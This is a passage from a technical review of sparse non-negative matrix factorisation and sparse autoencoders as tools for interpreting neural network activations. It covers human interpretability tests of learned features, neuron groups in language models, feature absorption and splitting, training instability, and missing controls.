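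Faces raise a different difficulty, because people do not seem to perceive them as lists of parts. Young, Hellawell and Hay demonstrated the composite-face effect in 1987 by joining the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. People were slower to recognise the top half when the halves were aligned than when they were offset, as if the aligned halves had merged into a new face. Tanaka and Farah reported a related part-whole effect in 1993. People who had learned a set of faces were better at telling a familiar nose from a different one when they saw the noses in the whole face than when they saw them alone. The advantage did not appear for scrambled faces, upside-down faces or houses.

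Both effects concern recognising individuals, which is a different task from saying what a basis image shows. Someone can see that a feature is a nose without knowing whose nose it is. A small local feature may therefore be easy to name but reveal little about the faces that use it. A prototype may be harder to name but reveal more, because it shows the whole arrangement that people use to recognise a face without isolating any one region.

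No published study appears to have asked people to judge the face features that NMF learns, with or without a sparseness constraint. Chang and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt. A judge would see the four photographs with the largest coefficients on a feature, plus an intruder with a small coefficient on that feature but a large one on another, and try to pick the intruder. Researchers could repeat this at several of Hoyer's sparseness levels, using the same photographs, 49 features and no negative values each time, so that only sparseness would vary.

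## Sparse factorisation of neural network activations

Researchers have asked judges to interpret features found in neural network activations, though nobody has done this for NMF's face features. When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each layer computes its activations, one number per neuron. In V ≈ WH, each column of V here holds one layer's activations for one input. A feature has one value per neuron, and its coefficient measures how strongly that pattern is present in the activations for an input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept the network has learned, such as fur or a day of the week. Single neurons are a poor guide to concepts because many respond to several unrelated ones.

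In a factorisation of neural network activations, a sparse feature involves few neurons, and sparse coefficients still mean that each input uses few features. Features can no longer be local, because the neurons in an activation vector have no natural neighbours. Reading a column of W also reveals little about what the feature represents, so researchers look at the inputs with the largest coefficients on it. How easy a feature is to interpret therefore depends on H at least as much as on W.

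### Parts of objects in image networks

Many image networks set every negative activation to zero, so plain NMF can factorise the activations directly. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied NMF to networks trained to classify photographs. A deep layer of such a network divides the photograph into a coarse grid and computes several hundred numbers for each position. Collins and colleagues made each position a column of V. Each feature then has one coefficient per position, and these coefficients form a heat map over the photograph.

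In photographs of a gymnast, a single feature covered most of her body. Two features separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The number of features therefore determined the size of the parts, without any sparseness constraint. For faces, each column of V was a whole image, so the parts appeared in W. Here each column is one position, so the parts appear in H as groups of positions with large coefficients.

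The researchers also compared heat maps with hand-drawn outlines, which the face studies lacked. Using one feature, they divided the area shared by the heat map and the whole object by the area covered by either. This overlap ranged from 41% to 65% over five sets of photographs, and rose to between 51% and 76% when a separate program refined the coarse heat maps. The heat maps therefore covered roughly the right regions but did not match their exact shapes.

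### People matching and naming image concepts

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could match learned features to regions of photographs. They learned ten features for each class of image with NMF, k-means clustering or PCA, and kept the five that mattered most to the network's classification. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose the matching feature from five candidates, each illustrated by five sample images. Each of the 157 participants saw features from only one method and one network. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

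| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, everyday objects and animals | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects and animals | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but it beat clustering significantly only with Inception-V3. Participants also described each feature in one or two words. Agreement between their descriptions differed significantly across methods only for the birds, where it was lowest for PCA. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first setting, people who saw PCA features were right 38% of the time but reported 78% confidence, the same level reported by people who saw NMF features.

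The matching test may have underrated PCA, because each PCA feature has a positive and a negative end, and the sample images showed only the positive one. The test also doesn't show that sparser coefficients are easier to interpret. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) measured sparseness for the same three methods on ResNet-50. None of PCA's coefficients were zero, compared with 44% of NMF's and 95% of those from clustering. Clustering should therefore have done best in the matching test if more zeros always helped, but it didn't.

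However, clustering had another advantage, which was that its features changed least when Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the photographs. PCA's features changed most, but PCA reconstructed the activations most accurately, with NMF close behind.

A later method, CRAFT, applies NMF to the activations of random crops from photographs. If a feature is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients on it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the feature into sub-concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested whether these explanations helped people predict a network's decisions on new images. In a task with huskies and wolves, participants given CRAFT's explanations reached 96% accuracy in the last session, compared with 63% without explanations and 73% with ACE, an earlier method that clusters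 the activations of image segments. CRAFT also helped somewhat with images of leaves, but on images of two fox species, participants did worse with it (49%) than without explanations (59%).

The researchers also ran an intruder test like the one for words. Participants saw five crops from the same class of image and looked for the one that belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. For sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. These are good results for readability, but the test did not include PCA features or vary sparseness.

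*CRAFT* also states that non-negativity encourages sparseness in both factors, but this does not always happen with network activations. Marvi and colleagues used 20 features to factorise the responses of several image networks to thousands of varied photographs. In the examples they show, both factors from plain NMF scored close to zero on Hoyer's scale, so they must have had few zeros. Their Bayesian version did produce sparse factors. Plain NMF may have produced fewer zeros here than the 44% on ResNet-50 because of the choice of layer, or because the photographs were of many kinds instead of a single class, but nobody has tested this.

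### Groups of neurons in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose activations are often negative, so plain NMF does not apply. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative values in the features but not in the coefficients. Each column of V holds the activations for one token. The algorithm repeats three steps:

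1. Find the best W for the current H by ordinary least squares.
2. In each column of W, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Update H by a multiplicative rule that keeps it non-negative.

The sparseness constraint applies to the features but not to the coefficients. Each feature is a small group of neurons, some of which may have negative weights. For GPT-2 Small, the researchers kept 5% of the entries, or about 154 of 3,072 neurons, because its layers are smaller. Features can still cancel where they share neurons, but if 100 features each used a random 1% of the neurons, each neuron would belong to only one feature on average.

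The researchers learned between 100 and 400 features for several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They trained on only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had generated to illustrate 20 concepts.

#### Automated labels and scores

GPT-4o-mini also labelled each feature, using the passages with the largest coefficients on it. One label was "Implementing / establishing". To check a label, the researchers generated five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones, and ran all ten through the network. For each sentence, they recorded the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. To get the concept-detection score, they divided the average similarity for the concept sentences by the average for the neutral ones and took the logarithm. The score is positive if the concept sentences have the higher average.

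More than 75% of the features had positive scores, but about half would be expected to even if the features were unrelated to their labels. The scores were similar to or better than those of published sparse autoencoders, the most common method for this task, and better than those of autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences.

A second test, called steering, checked whether a feature affects what the network produces. The researchers strengthened one feature while the network continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths, each with the feature and its negative, and generated eight continuations for each combination. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2, separately for how well it expressed the concept and for fluency. The researchers kept the best result for each feature.

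This test covered Llama and Gemma, with 100 features per layer. The semi-non-negative features beat the sparse autoencoders at every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised baseline, which subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama, the average for expression and fluency combined ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 across layers.

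Shafran and colleagues compared the automated ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. This supports the ratings of the generated text, but it does not show that people could work out what a feature means, because a language model produced the labels.

The weekday features provide stronger evidence that some neuron groups are real components of the network. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers separated the neurons shared by all seven weekday features from those exclusive to one. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the network's scores for all seven days as the next word. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. For example, amplifying Sunday's neurons raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores for the other six days by between 0.4 and 2.0.

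#### Keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the neurons

An appendix to the same paper describes an experiment that varies how sparse the features are but keeps the method, the network (Llama) and the training sentences the same. Most studies of sparseness lack such an experiment. The table shows scores averaged over the tested layers.

| Share of neurons kept | Average detection score | Layers where detection was best | Average steering score | Layers where steering was best |
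| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.70 | 2 of 6 | 0.29 | 5 of 5 |
| 5% | 1.60 | 0 of 6 | 0.25 | 0 of 5 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 4 of 6 | 0.22 | 0 of 5 |

The sparsest features were best for steering at every layer. For detection, sparseness made no consistent difference, although Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as optimal on both tests. Most differences are small compared with the variation among features in the same layer. The experiment did not include features that use all the neurons, so it cannot show how much better sparse features are than those.

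### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders put the sparseness on the coefficients instead. The autoencoder has two parts. For an input whose activations are v, the encoder computes the coefficients h:

h = max(0, Av + b)

where A is a matrix and b a list of constants, both learned, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as Wh, so the columns of W are the features, as before. Training minimises, on average over all inputs,

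Σ (vᵢ − (Wh)ᵢ)² + λ Σ hⱼ

This method is Hoyer's 2002 non-negative sparse coding with an encoder added and negative values allowed in v and W. As in Hoyer's method, each feature usually has a fixed length of 1. The encoder makes the method practical for very large collections of text because it computes the coefficients in one step, rather than solving a new minimisation for each token, but these may not be the best coefficients for the learned features.

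*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes several versions that, unlike this penalty, do not shrink the strong coefficients. The simplest, top-k, keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. k is commonly between 32 and 150. Another version sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

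An autoencoder usually has several times as many features as the layer has neurons. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few concepts at a time. The sparsity penalty does not make the features themselves sparse, so each one may involve every neuron.

| Method | One column of V | Constraint on the features | Constraint on the coefficients |
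| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collins and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | One position in a photograph | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| CRAFT | One crop of a photograph | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Shafran and colleagues | One token | Sparse, either sign | Non-negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually one token | Either sign | Sparse and non-negative |

### Absorption, splitting and prototypes

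Sparse coefficients can make a feature misleading through what Barez and colleagues call absorption. In their example, a feature for words that start with S may stay at zero for "short" because a separate feature for "short" includes part of its direction.

The sparsity penalty can be lower when one feature combines two directions than when each has its own feature. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with S and one for everything else about the word. Two separate features need coefficients of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature of length 1 that combines both directions needs a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ, and gives the same reconstruction. An analyst who relied on the separate starts-with-S feature to find words starting with S would then miss "short", even though the network represents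 its first letter.

Features split when the analyst allows more of them. A feature that responds to "bank" in every sense may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is helpful. It may also split into features for particular words, from which the analyst learns little about the concept.

Both effects resemble the drift towards prototypes, because sparse coefficients favour features that each account for more of an input. Suppose every input combines one of ten subjects with one of ten tones of voice. An exact description needs only 20 features if each input may use two of them, but 100 if it may use only one. Each of those 100 features is a prototype for one combination of subject and tone. Setting k too low can therefore produce the wrong features even if the reconstruction is perfect.

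Absorption is the closer parallel, because it combines two components into one feature, as Hoyer's penalty does with two bars. Splitting differs from the drift towards prototypes in two ways. First, a face prototype rebuilds most of a face alone, while a feature for river banks is typically one of dozens that rebuild a single token's activations. Second, splitting appears when the number of features grows, but Hoyer kept the number at 49 and got prototypes by making the coefficients sparser.

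Splitting may also reflect how the network organises concepts. Shafran and colleagues factorised their features again with fewer and fewer components, and the features for individual days merged into broader ones, such as a feature for the weekend. In Llama, a broad feature promoted on average 46% of the words that its narrower components promoted, compared with 5% for unrelated features. They used no sparse coefficients in this test, so a penalty on the coefficients cannot explain the hierarchy.

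*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, in which general and specific concepts had perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level could overlap. A new autoencoder recovered both kinds of relation, but existing ones did not, including one designed for hierarchies. The new encoder picks the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then finds the best match to the remainder. The standard encoder chooses all its features at once, so it cannot account for what other features already explain. The new version's coefficients are sparse too, so the improvement came from how it chooses features rather than from sparseness itself.

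### Too sparse, not sparse enough and different every time

Choosing the level of sparseness is difficult. When Shafran and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for comparison, a weak sparseness penalty made features active too often, and a strong one left many features that were never active. They trained 252 autoencoders and evaluated 2,520 saved versions to find usable ones. They warn that their small data set and limit of 100 features made training less stable, so larger autoencoders may be easier to tune. According to Barez and colleagues, though, 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder can be never or almost never active.

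*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that autoencoders with a fixed number of active features often get worse when that number is changed after training. In the paper's new version of the autoencoder, reconstruction improves with every feature the encoder adds. But better reconstruction at a given sparseness is not a reliable sign of better features. Barez and colleagues cite benchmark results in which such gains often failed to carry over to other tasks.

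Their survey also describes a network in which forcing activations to be sparse partly hid information instead of removing it. Researchers had changed the network so that strongly active neurons suppressed the others. More neurons then responded to only one concept each, but the suppressed neurons still carried many mixed concepts at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified them again. A measure of sparseness that gives little weight to small values could miss these weak signals.

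Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, according to the survey. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. An analyst who names a rare feature may therefore be describing a product of one training run rather than a property of the network. The problem was smaller for NMF on varied photographs of faces, where most of the 36 features reappeared almost unchanged.

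The instability arises partly because the factorisation may not be unique. Dictionary learning algorithms are guaranteed to recover the true features only when those features overlap little, and features in language models probably overlap a good deal. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to describe autoencoder features as one valid approximation rather than as the true features. They also mention recent work that retrains the network together with the autoencoder to keep the features perpendicular, which makes the coefficients unique. Because retraining changes the network, this method does not identify the original network's features.

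The survey overstates the uniqueness of NMF solutions. It states that the factorisation is unique if each feature appears in at least one "pure" example, and cites Donoho and Stodden. The two-armed figure is a counterexample. When its four complete images are used as the features, they meet this condition, but they are not the only solution.

### Accuracy, dense alternatives and missing controls

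Sparse descriptions of a network can also leave out some of what it does. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with sparse approximations. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half the test prompts. An analyst who understood every feature in such an approximation could therefore still misunderstand the original network.

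In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual form of sparseness is too restrictive. A transcoder, a common sparse replacement for an MLP block, builds its output from a few features. Their method instead chooses a few small sublayers for each token, and each sublayer can use all of the block's hidden values. On four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it approximated the original blocks more accurately than transcoders at the same sparseness. It was also competitive on 34 tests of how specialised and steerable its components were. It achieved these scores without building each output from a few fixed features, although its choice of sublayers is still sparse.

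Dense features can be useful too. The supervised baseline in the steering tests is a difference between two averages, so it will usually involve every neuron. Barez and colleagues report that supervised methods often do better than sparse autoencoders at detection and steering. The success of these methods shows that a feature can work without being sparse, but not that density helps, because they also use labelled examples. The survey also cites a 2026 result in which independent component analysis, which has no sparseness penalty, performed about as well as sparse autoencoders. PCA did worse than autoencoders on detection and steering, so removing sparseness is not enough to get good features.

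Some concepts should also have dense coefficients. In a collection of English text, a feature for "this is English" would apply to nearly every token, much as the baseline feature applied to every sample of cancer cells. A penalty on the coefficients adds to the loss each time that feature is active, and if each token is limited to k features, that feature takes one of the k places.

Automated scores need a control that repeats the whole procedure on a network with random weights, which Shafran and colleagues did not include. Such a network has learned nothing, but sentences that share words can still produce similar activations in it, so some of its features could get sensible labels and positive detection scores. Only the amount by which the trained network scored higher would be evidence of concepts it had learned.
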